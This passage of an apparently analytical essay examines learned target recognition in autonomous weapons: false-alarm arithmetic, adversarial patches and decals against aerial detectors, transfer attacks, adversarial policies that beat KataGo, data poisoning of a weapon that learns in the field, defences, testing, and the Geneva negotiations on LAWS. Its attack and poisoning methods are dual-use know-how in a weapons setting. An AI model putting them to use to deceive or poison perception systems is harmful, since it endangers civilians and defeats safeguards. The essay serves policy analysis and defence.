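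Whether it would depends heavily on how rare the targets are, as with the Patriot shootdowns. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 20 of them are targets. A recogniser finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles. That makes 19 targets and about 20 other vehicles, so roughly half of the 39 vehicles it flags are not targets. The threshold changes the balance, as these invented figures show:

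| Threshold | Targets flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are not targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% (20 of 20) | 10% (98 of 980) | 83% |
| Middle | 95% (19 of 20) | 2% (20 of 980) | 51% |
| High | 70% (14 of 20) | 0.2% (2 of 980) | 12% |

Commanders who want to spare civilians can choose the high threshold and let six targets go. They may not have that choice in missile defence, where a miss can also kill civilians.

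Published error rates can be hard to use in this calculation. CSIS gives Zvook's false positive rate as 1.6 percent, which could mean that 1.6 percent of its alerts are false or that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set off an alert. For the vehicles on the road, the first meaning would give less than one mistaken flag and the second about 16. Error rates also change with the surroundings. If the 2 percent rate came from tests in familiar scenes and rose to 10 percent on a new road, the recogniser would flag 98 vehicles by mistake.

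Even if half the vehicles a recogniser picks out are not targets, it could still be better than soldiers working on their own. If soldiers alone would pick out 18 of the targets and wrongly pick 5 percent of the other vehicles, they would attack 49 vehicles by mistake. Using the recogniser at its middle threshold would reduce that number by about 29 and catch one more target. But if it is cheap and fast enough for the army to use on ten such roads instead of one, the number of mistakes rises to about 196. Better recognition reduces the risk to each passing vehicle, but whether fewer civilians die depends on how many more attacks it makes possible.

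A second look by the recogniser helps less than an independent check would, because if the background caused an error the first time, it will probably cause the same error a second later. If the two looks were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging the same vehicle both times would be 2 percent of 2 percent, or one in 2,500. A person who checks the 39 flagged images may make different mistakes from the software and could remove most of the false alarms, with far less work than checking all 1,000 vehicles.

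### Recognising something new without learning on the job

Hua argues that a weapon replacing human judgement must be able to improve through contact with its surroundings, because the battlefield is uncertain. This argument treats generalising and adapting as the same ability. A recogniser generalises when it gives the right answer for an image that was not among its training examples, such as a familiar tank behind an unfamiliar tree. It adapts when its formula changes in response to what happens. A frozen model can generalise, as Shaya's networks did with varying success while remaining unchanged throughout the tests.

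The Ukrainian evidence also concerns perception and guidance, not weapons that change their own attack rules. CSIS describes the systems in use as limited to basic recognition and tracking. It also claims that machine learning allows a system to learn from each operation, but engineers collect the new data and retrain the models between missions. ZIR's model, for example, is trained before it is installed on the drone, and a person still decides whether to strike.

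Hua's example of a system that learns by itself is AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. It could play as many games as necessary, and each one ended with an undisputed winner. An FPV drone destroys itself in its only attack. Even a drone that returned would often be unable to detect whether the lorry it hit was carrying soldiers.

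## How learned perception is deceived

A frozen model doesn't change once it is in service, so to an adversary it is another fixed rule set, but one that nobody wrote and nobody can read in full. YOLOv3, an object detector attacked in several of the studies below, has more than 60 million adjustable numbers, according to *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with a copy can print the numbers, but no line of the printout corresponds to a rule such as "has a turret" or "is longer than seven metres".

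Learning before deployment therefore does not answer the argument from circumvention. It may produce a better rule, but an adversary who finds a gap in it can use that gap against every weapon that carries the model. The owner also loses the advantage of being able to find gaps by reading the rule. An engineer who reads "faster than 250 m/s" knows that a slow drone will get through, but the owner of a learned model has to test it to find its gaps, just as the enemy does.

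### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned model misclassifies it. The search for one is like training in reverse: the attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to increase the error. Wang, Lau and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ limited to the set Δ

where x is the image, y its correct label, f the model, L the error and δ the alteration. Δ contains the alterations that the attacker is able to make. It might allow a tiny change to every pixel, or any change at all to the pixels on a car's roof.

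A toy model shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to deceive a classifier. The image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight of +0.03 or −0.03, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to show a tank. A picture of a tank has a total of 2.75, which gives a score of 0.94. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3, to −0.25, and the score falls to 0.44. A person would still see a tank. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03, a hundredth as much.

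The images that score exactly at the threshold form the model's decision boundary. If the weapon attacks when the score is above 0.9, an adversary only has to move the image across that boundary, and in the toy model changing each pixel by less than 0.002 is enough. The air-defence gun in earlier sections uses so few measurements that an adversary must change one of them a lot, whereas an image recogniser has thousands of inputs, so small changes to each can add up. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but a common explanation of adversarial examples is that the networks behave much like one when the input changes only slightly.

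### Attacking a model without having it

This calculation requires a copy of the model or many chances to test it. An attacker who has neither can use a substitute model. Models trained on similar images for the same task tend to rely on some of the same features, so a pattern that misleads one may mislead another. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an early method for camouflaging whole vehicles, in which the attacker trains a second model to imitate the detector and then looks for the camouflage that gets the lowest score from that model.

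Attacks transfer more easily between models derived from the same original. Wang, Lau and colleagues computed a patch to fool a version of YOLOv3 trained to find cars in aerial pictures. They pasted it into test images for a second version, which they had retrained on 780 pictures of one street. The second version's average confidence that a car was present fell from 0.96 to 0.36, although they had not used that version to compute the patch. For a much smaller detector with a newer design, average confidence fell less, from 0.66 to 0.55. The first result supports the earlier warning that weaknesses can pass from an existing model to one retrained from it.

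Other attacks barely work on models they were not optimised against. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, optimised decals for vehicle roofs against two models and tested them in simulation on a range of others. On the four object detectors they tested, the decals' success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points above that of a control decal of the same size. The decals were more effective against some models that label an image pixel by pixel.

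### From the screen to the car roof

A digital attacker edits the image, but a physical attacker can change only the scene, and has to print a pattern, attach it to something, and hope that the camera captures enough of it. Shrestha and colleagues note that printers cannot reproduce every colour, the decal has to fit on one flat panel, and fine detail disappears at altitude. In their set-up, a two-metre decal carried a pattern of 256 by 256 cells, but each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so the decal took up only about 36 by 36 pixels, and roughly 50 cells blurred into each pixel. Sunlight, shadow and the viewing angle then alter what remains of the pattern.

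The attack that works best in digital tests may not work best in the real world. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested patches on car roofs and printed strips laid on the ground around the cars. In digital tests on a street scene, the strips cut the detector's scores by 81 percent and the roof patches by 71 percent. With real cars, filmed from a tenth floor, the roof patches cut the average score by 66 to 80 percent, but the strips cut it by only 57 percent on one car and 25 percent on another. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also found that strips did better than roof patches in digital tests. They suggest that strips depend on being in exactly the right place relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

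Wang, Lau and colleagues recently repeated the roof experiment on a similar street and compared three versions of YOLOv3. The ARMOR in their title is a training method meant to resist such patches and is unrelated to the Los Angeles airport program. The table gives each version's average confidence that the car was there. Detectors usually report an object when their confidence is above 0.50.

| Detector | No patch | Printed patch |
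|---|---|---|
| Trained on general aerial pictures | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Retrained on the street | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Retrained on the street with ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.75 |

A sheet of printed paper made a car almost invisible to an ordinary detector, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who had the original model and pictures of the street used in the test. The targets were civilian cars in good view of an ordinary camera.

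Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decals and detected no effect. Their test could only rule out a success rate above 13.3 percent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the decals may have worked as expected or not at all. They cite an earlier study by Hartnett and colleagues, which concluded that attacking overhead detectors with printed patches is much harder than previous work had suggested. Part of any measured effect may come from simply having something on the roof, since patches with random patterns cut the scores by 22 to 51 percent in digital tests by Du and colleagues. The physical threat is real, but its size depends heavily on the detector and on what the attacker knows about it.

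These attacks were all evasion attacks, designed to keep a car from being detected. None of the physical tests covered redirection, which would mean raising the score of a harmless object.

### Tyres, somersaults and a new viewing angle

Armed forces can confuse a recogniser with ordinary objects instead of an optimised pattern. In 2023 satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at the Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, publicly cited the tyres as an unclassified example of how computer vision fails. She said many models that recognise a plane from above have difficulty once there are tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took her remarks as confirmation that Russia meant to confuse missiles, while The Defense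 Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) described this only as the likely aim.

Moore's remark is good evidence that tyres confuse some models, but weaker evidence of what Russia intended or whether the tactic worked. The War Zone names no missile that missed because of the tyres. Some of the Ukrainian missiles it refers to compare an infrared image with stored pictures, and such a seeker may contain no learned model. In that case, the tyres would counter template matching as much as learned perception. Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, probably to redirect missiles from the real bombers onto empty concrete.

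The second case, from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, is a test of a system for detecting people who approach a squad. Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre about it. According to Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree that he had stripped. The system detected none of the eight.

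In an extract published by Business Insider, Scharre explains that the system had learned to detect only people walking. The marines did not need access to the model to fool it. They needed only a fair guess about its training examples, which they had helped to make. An enemy would have less information to guess from. The story is a recollection retold in a book, not a published test, and Scharre told Task and Purpose that it did not show what AI could do even in 2023. A system trained on years of varied footage would probably recognise a somersaulting marine, though the marines could then look for another way to fool it.

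The third case involved no adversary. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor looking at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. In Simpson's account, the 90 percent was the program's confidence in its own answers, though people often retell it as the accuracy the Air Force believed the program had.

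A minimum score might have caught some of the errors that Shaya's radar networks made at unfamiliar angles, but Simpson's program gave high scores to answers that were mostly wrong. A rule that lets a weapon attack only when the score is above 0.9 offers little protection against such a model.

### Go as a test without sensors

Experiments with the board game Go show that learned systems can be deceived even without poor training data, weak models or bad cameras. Two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capturing stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program, learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. It receives the exact board position, and its opponent can only make legal moves.

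Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Their program could check how KataGo would respond to any position, but it could not see KataGo's weights. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72 percent of the time.

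The attacking program loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attacking program also beat other strong Go programs without further training. Human experts have learned the method and can beat these programs without a computer's help.

An earlier version of the attack tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues added a hand-written rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The rule stopped the trick completely and hardly changed KataGo's strength. They then trained a new attacker against the protected program, and this attacker discovered the ring.

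Nobody has found such a simple rule against the ring, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was adversarial training, which adds examples of the attack to the training data. KataGo's developers had done this since December 2022, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, its strategy changed only slightly and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. The extra training used 8 percent as much computing as the defence. They also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. The developers added the new attacks to the training data in February 2024, but another attacker beat the updated program in 56 percent of games, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

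For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, beat it in 81 percent of games at a setting of 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, and the ring worked on that too. People find the variants of the ring almost equally easy to defend against, but the program apparently has to learn each one separately.

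Adversarial training stopped attacks that the defenders already knew, and new attacks took more effort when the program searched deeply. Later work has looked for a better network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used the ring attack to test a design meant to take in more of the whole board. Given the results of Tseng and colleagues, a network's success against an existing attacker would be weak evidence that a newly trained one would fail.

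The attacker in Go could play against a perfect copy of KataGo as often as it liked. An enemy who captures a munition and extracts its model can also test the model on computers in a laboratory. The important difference is that he would have to simulate the sensors and the surroundings accurately, which Go does not require.

### What the defences have achieved

Defenders of learned perception answer that engineers can train against attacks, add other sensors, or prove that a model is safe from certain changes. Training against attacks, known as adversarial training, often lowers an image recognition model's accuracy on normal pictures. Wang, Lau and colleagues report that it has lowered accuracy by up to 20 percent in earlier work, and that one method for object detectors lowered it by 36 percent. In a weapon, lower accuracy may mean more attacks on the wrong vehicles. Wang, Lau and colleagues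 also found the standard method too unstable to use with the few hundred labelled pictures they had.

ARMOR is similar to adversarial training but needs less computation. It blacks out the background in many of the training pictures, so that the model has to rely on the car itself, and puts random patches on the cars, so that the model learns to recognise cars that have something on them. The model held up against the printed patch, and in digital tests it kept an average confidence of 0.62 when the attacker knew about the defence. The other defences in the comparison fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. But when Wang, Lau and colleagues varied the attack, the strongest version lowered the model's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold for reporting a car.

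Certified robustness is meant to end this cycle by proving that no alteration within a stated limit can change the model's answer. One method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and combines the results. If the model labels 990 of 1,000 copies "tank", a small alteration to the original cannot change the majority result. These methods have worked poorly in practice for object detectors. According to Wang, Lau and colleagues, smoothing needs thousands of runs per video frame, and its guarantee covers small changes spread over the image, not a patch. In their tests, even a patch with a random pattern cut the smoothed detector's confidence to 0.46. ObjectSeeker, which does certify detectors against patches, fails when the patches are large or there are several of them. A proof also covers only the alterations someone thought to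 include, and a limit on pixel changes would not have covered a marine hiding under a cardboard box.

Using several kinds of sensor makes some tricks much harder. A printed patch changes a vehicle's colours but hardly affects its heat or radar echo. How much this helps depends on how the weapon combines the sensors. Suppose it has a camera and a radar, and an attacker can fool each of them half the time, independently. If the weapon attacks only when both identify a target, the attacker must fool both to make it attack the wrong object, which works 25 percent of the time. Fooling either one is enough to evade it, which works 75 percent of the time. If one sensor is enough to trigger an attack, the attacker can misdirect the weapon 75 percent of the time and evade it 25 percent of the time. A commander who cares most about bystanders should therefore usually require both sensors to agree and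 accept more missed targets.

The figures also depend on the sensors failing independently, but two Patriot batteries watching the same aircraft did not fail independently. The physical patch studies above each tested attacks on a camera alone, so they do not show how much a second kind of sensor would have helped. A different sensor does not guarantee protection either, because if the tyres at Engels do confuse Ukrainian missiles, they do so in infrared.

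Retraining after an attack remains the most practical of these defences, but it has to be fast. Moore complained that a military might spend six months training a model to recognise aircraft despite the tyres on their wings, only for the enemy to put something else there the next day.

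## Changing the rules after deployment: human updates and learning in the field

Moore's six months measure how fast an organisation learns. Engineers at a base can defeat a countermeasure by changing the weapon's rules and sending out the new version, so critics of fixed rules are wrong to assume that the weapon itself has to learn. The choice between updates by engineers and learning in the weapon depends on how quickly each can defeat a countermeasure, and on what else each might change in the weapon's behaviour.

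### Three ways to change a weapon

People can rewrite the rules after a weapon is deployed. When a radar appears with an unfamiliar pulse pattern, aircraft record the signal, analysts measure it, and engineers add an entry to the library of known radars. Before crews load the entry, testers check that it doesn't also match a friendly radar. Aegis crews prepare some changes in advance. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, a ship's doctrine review board, made up of officers and senior enlisted sailors, reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of settings. The captain can activate these to change how the ship responds without anyone having to write a new rule during combat.

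People can also retrain and retest a learned model between missions. They usually start from a working model rather than training a large one from scratch, which can be slow. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed about 40 days and 29 million games. Collecting examples for an update may take longer than the training. The team behind Zvook, the Ukrainian acoustic network, needs about a week to collect recordings of a new type of drone.

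The remaining possibility is that the weapon learns in the field, with no human approving the change. If a drone records camera footage and people at the base use it to retrain the model and test the new version, that is still a human update, even though the data came from the field.

### How long a weapon stays exposed

Suppose each fix works for A weeks before the enemy finds a counter, and the owner then needs U weeks to field the next fix. A full cycle lasts A + U weeks, and the weapon is exposed for U of them. The share of time for which it is exposed is therefore

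U / (A + U)

If each fix works for 6 weeks and the next one takes 2 weeks, the weapon is exposed for 2 of every 8 weeks, or 25 percent of the time. If the next fix takes 26 weeks, the weapon is exposed 81 percent of the time.

| Time to field the next fix | Each fix lasts 1 week | Each fix lasts 6 weeks | Each fix lasts 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 week | 50% | 14% | 4% |
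| 2 weeks | 67% | 25% | 7% |
| 26 weeks | 96% | 81% | 50% |

A team as fast as Zvook's would be exposed 14 percent of the time against an enemy who needs six weeks to find each counter. A team that took six months, the delay Moore complained about, would be exposed 81 percent of the time. The enemy in Moore's example needed only a day, so even a team that updated its model in a week would be exposed for seven days in every eight.

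Doubling the time each fix lasts helps exactly as much as halving the time to the next one, because only the ratio of the two matters. Engineers who can't work faster can try to make each version harder to beat. Relying on updates alone is risky, since in the Go experiments a program that had been through nine rounds of them still lost most of its games to a newly trained attacker.

The update time in the formula includes both the time needed to notice the countermeasure and the time needed to fix the problem, but these affect bystanders differently. If an enemy is redirecting the weapon onto civilians, its owner can switch it off as soon as he notices. Suppose each fix lasts six weeks, noticing takes half a week, and the repair takes another week and a half. The weapon is then dangerous for 6 percent of the time and out of service for 19 percent. Prompt, accurate reports of what the weapon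 hit would therefore protect more people than faster repairs.

Rushing updates can also introduce faults. With an eight-week cycle, engineers release about 6.5 updates a year. If each has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year is 12 percent. Suppose the engineers save a week by cutting tests, and the risk per update rises to 5 percent. The weapon is then exposed for 14 percent of the time instead of 25, but the yearly chance of a serious fault rises to 32 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the shortest update time is not automatically the safest.

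All of this assumes that the enemy starts looking for a counter only after each fix appears. An enemy who saves up several countermeasures, as Britain held back chaff, can use them one after another and leave the owner exposed for much longer.

### What learning in the field adds

A weapon that learned in the field could cut the update time from weeks to minutes. It would need no radio link, which would help where jammers cover the target or a drone is 200 kilometres from its operator. It could also adjust to local conditions that nobody at the base had recorded. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* argues generally that weapons should be adaptable because designers cannot foresee every context, but in its military example, the Aegis review board, people do the adapting.

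The weapon gains this speed only if it can detect that it has been fooled. A jammer can often detect that a radar is still tracking its aircraft, which gives it feedback to learn from. A munition that classifies a disguised tank as a haystack flies on and gets no feedback that it was wrong. One that attacks is destroyed, so it can't learn from the result. Jammers and some reusable drones are better able than most munitions to survive their mistakes and measure them, so learning in the field suits them better.

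### Teaching the weapon the wrong lesson

An enemy can exploit a learning weapon by controlling what it learns from, which researchers call data poisoning. Suppose the air-defence gun is allowed to adjust its own speed limit, which starts at 250 m/s. The gun counts any object that passes without attacking as harmless, and keeps the limit at least 10 m/s above the fastest harmless object so far.

The enemy sends an unarmed drone past at 245 m/s. The gun holds fire and raises its limit, the speed above which it fires, to 255 m/s. The next drone flies at 250, and the limit goes up to 260. Each flight raises the limit by 5 m/s, and after 71 flights it stands at 605. The enemy's 600 m/s missiles now get through, and he has lost no drones. Against the fixed gun, he could find the limit with ten flights and four drones, but he could not change it.

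An enemy can also use poisoning to redirect the gun's fire. If the gun lowers its speed limit whenever a slow object attacks, a few slow armed drones will teach it to fire at helicopters and light aircraft. Engineers could prevent the worst of this by keeping the limit between, say, 200 and 300 m/s, so that the enemy could shift it by no more than 50 m/s. But that restriction is itself a fixed rule, which learning was supposed to replace.

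Real learning systems have the same basic weakness as this gun, though an enemy would find them harder to steer because they have far more numbers to adjust and noisier data. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* concludes from research on network intrusion detection software that more adaptable classifiers are more open to manipulation. An attacker can flood such a classifier with false alarms about harmless activity while making dangerous activity harder to detect. A similar attack on a weapon would both redirect it and help the enemy evade it.

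Secure software doesn't help much against poisoning. The essay on the Oxford Politics Blog describes a DARPA project called HACMS, which used mathematical models to generate code that intruders could not take over. But an enemy can poison what the gun learns without taking over its code, by flying drones past it. The code still runs as the engineers intended, and its measurements of the drones are accurate.

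The same trick can work when people do the retraining, because some of their recordings also come from the enemy. But an analyst who finds 71 unarmed drones in the data, each slightly faster than the last, can investigate why, and the team can keep the old version in service until they know.

### Forgotten skills and diverging copies

A learning weapon can get worse even without enemy interference. It uses the same adjustable numbers for old tasks and new ones, so a change that makes it better at one task can make it worse at another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

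Even a recogniser with one adjustable number can become less accurate in old conditions when it learns from new ones. In this example, it labels a vehicle a tank if the engine is warmer than the ground by more than that number of degrees. On cold nights, tanks are 30 degrees warmer and lorries 15, so a limit of 22 separates them. On hot days, tanks are only 12 degrees warmer and lorries 5, and the weapon learns a limit of 8. With that limit, it labels every lorry a tank on the next cold night.

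A network with millions of parameters has more room for both lessons, but it can fail in a similar way if all its recent examples come from one setting. Engineers at a base can mix old examples into the new training and repeat the old tests before releasing an update. A small munition has less memory and computing power for this, and nobody is there to check the result.

Copies of a weapon that learn separately also diverge. After a month in different places, 100 munitions may have 100 different decision functions. If one of them hits a bus, investigators have to recover the version that did it, and repairing that version may not fix the other 99. The munitions could stay alike by sharing what they learn, but sharing requires the radio link that learning in the field was meant to make unnecessary, and it could spread the effects of one munition's poisoned data to all the others.

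Using several different models for the same task helps because an enemy who has beaten one has not necessarily beaten the others. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* warns that a single model used everywhere is a single point of failure, and recommends that developers build several and regularly revisit or rebuild them. An armed force could do this with five tested models, for example, without letting any of them change in flight.

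### Testing a weapon that keeps changing

Test results apply only to the version tested. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faultless trials per version, so testing five models would take 15,000. Testing a hundred munitions that each changed daily would take 300,000 trials a day, and the results would be out of date the next day.

The essay on the Oxford Politics Blog uses a robot called Gaak to illustrate the unpredictability of learning machines. In 2002, Gaak took part in an experiment at the Magna Science Centre in South Yorkshire in which predator robots hunted others. Left alone for 15 minutes, it found a gap in a barrier, crossed a car park and reached the M1 motorway, where a motorist nearly collided with it. This is weak evidence against learning, because a robot with a fixed rule to follow a wall until it ends might have escaped the same way. The escape had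 at least as much to do with the lack of supervision and the gap in the barrier as with learning.

Lundgren and Wood make a more careful case. They connect their doubts about testing weapons that learn in real time to two articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. Lundgren and Wood conclude that weapons that learn in real time would probably be illegal to use, and that states have good reason to ban them in advance.

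The argument is strong against a weapon that can rewrite its own conditions for attack. At one point Lundgren and Wood seem to extend it to any weapon that can change its internal states. That would go too far, since every missile changes its internal state when it switches from searching to tracking.

The strength of the objection also depends on how much learning can change the weapon. If the gun may only move its speed limit between 200 and 300 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, there are 101 possible versions, and testers can try every one. If it may adjust 20 settings with 101 values each, there are about 10⁴⁰, too many to test. Testers could instead run the learning process through many simulated campaigns, but the enemy will choose some of the weapon's experience, so testers would have to think of the most harmful sequence the enemy could arrange. The objection is therefore decisive against open-ended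 learning but much weaker against a weapon that adjusts a few settings within tested bounds. It is weaker still if the weapon learns only how to fly in a crosswind or which radio frequency to use, because neither changes what it attacks.

### Rules on weapons that change themselves

The American requirement that people be able to quickly reprogram an autonomous weapon favours human updates. Diplomats have tried to deal with learning in the field more directly, through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which negotiates in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control, such as ensuring that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including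 through real-time machine learning".

The draft does not define mission parameters, but the term presumably covers the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks mentioned in a neighbouring measure. A weapon sent to attack tanks inside a marked square could then stay within all its parameters and still revise its model of what a tank looks like. Another provision recommends a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. That would include a revised model, but lawyers cannot review a change that a munition makes in flight.

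The strongest restriction in the December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. The restriction does not mention learning, but a weapon with open-ended learning might well fall under it, for the reasons that Lundgren and Wood give.

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants objected to the word "significantly" on 28 January 2026, when the chair consulted observers, including civil society groups and states outside the convention. A few pointed out that armed forces update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each modification. Others said that legal reviews and testing should be obligations, not recommendations.

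Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the group revised the part of the draft containing the clause during its March session and debated it again over the last two days. The chair issued another rolling text on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In August, the ICRC urged states in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to preserve the July draft's detailed measures for human control and to keep the demand for testing in realistic and variable environments.

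By the last session, delegates were arguing about the word "substantial" in the provision on reviewing modified weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 2 September debate, records that Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about the term. The United Kingdom proposed "material impact" instead, because lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with that standard. Some delegations wanted to delete the provision altogether, while Ukraine, Spain, Peru and Panama defended it.

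Utrecht University's delegation suggested testing weapons in environments that represent their anticipated use, since the latest wording had dropped the word "variable". It also suggested that states keep operational logs so that they can reconstruct how a weapon functioned. Both suggestions would be particularly useful for weapons that change. Without logs, investigators might never learn which version of a self-modifying weapon carried out an attack.

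The next day the chair circulated a revised draft that used "material" throughout. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous and described the changes to paragraph 37(d) as mainly stylistic. Judging by the order of the measures, 37(d) was probably the clause on machine learning. Delegates were due to negotiate paragraphs 34 to 37 informally that evening, so the wording could still change. The group then adopted its final report by consensus (later transcript, United Nations, 2026).

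Whether a rule says "significantly" or "material", states still have to decide which version of the weapon to measure a change against. Each of the 71 drones raised the poisoned gun's limit by 2 percent or less, which few people would call material, yet together they more than doubled it. A rule would cover the total increase only if it required states to compare the weapon with the version people last tested and approved.

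## Whether the laws of war can be written as rules

Engineers may be able to change a weapon's rules in a week or two, but international humanitarian law (IHL) limits which rules they can choose. Some parts of IHL are specific enough to be written into a weapon as fixed rules. The parts that determine whom a force may attack mostly are not, because they depend on facts that sensors cannot measure and on words such as "excessive" that have no fixed value.

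### A man with a rifle

Suppose a drone's camera shows a man carrying a rifle along a track outside a village. He could be a fighter, a guard, a hunter, or a soldier on his way to surrender. Three principles in the ICRC's text of the treaty *Additional Protocol I of 1977* determine whether the drone may attack him.

Distinction means that armed forces must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and attack only the military ones. For the man on the track, it gives these results:

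| Who he is | May the drone attack him? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the enemy's armed forces | Yes, unless he is surrendering or incapacitated | Which organisation he belongs to |
| Watchman at a shop | No, unless he takes a direct part in the fighting | Whom he works for and what he is doing |
| Hunter | No, unless he takes a direct part in the fighting | What he means to shoot |
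| Soldier surrendering | No, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape | Whether he has clearly shown his intention |

In each of these cases, the rifle is not enough to show whether the person is a lawful target. The answer can also change with time, because civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. On a literal reading, a farmer who shot at a patrol this morning may be protected again this afternoon.

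Proportionality matters if the man is a fighter and a family is picking fruit nearby. It prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attackers anticipate. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that this is also customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Chatham House (2018) explains that planners must consider whether the attack would cause the harm and whether they could have expected it, then weigh that harm against the advantage. Stopping a man who is directing artillery at a column of troops brings a far greater military advantage than stopping one who is guarding a disused bridge, though the two may look the same from the air. The treaty does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and an ICRC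 report on an expert meeting notes that doubts regularly arise about specific attacks.

Precautions in attack are the steps planners must take to avoid mistakes and reduce harm. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. Here, that might mean watching the man for another ten minutes, waiting until the family leaves, or using a smaller weapon. But if he is about to ambush a patrol, ten minutes may be too long, so what is feasible also depends on the situation.

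The treaty does have a default similar to ending a written rule with "in all other cases, hold fire." If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must consider him one, but the treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. If a drone attacked every man who had a 90 percent chance of being a fighter, about one in ten of the people it attacked would not be fighters.

Even provisions that look much easier to program can require the weapon to determine why someone is acting as they are. For example, the Protocol prohibits attacks on a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but it does not protect airborne troops in this way.

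### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is more optimistic. He argued in a 2009 book that robots could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers, who can commit crimes out of anger, fear and frustration. He told Robohub that the logic in such a robot "doesn't have to be deep", because the law is so explicit in many cases.

With funding from the US Army, his laboratory built a prototype that it called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works:

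1. The robot's control software proposes an attack. People must already have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The governor converts data from the sensors and the mission plan into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when to fire. If any prohibition applies, it suppresses the attack.
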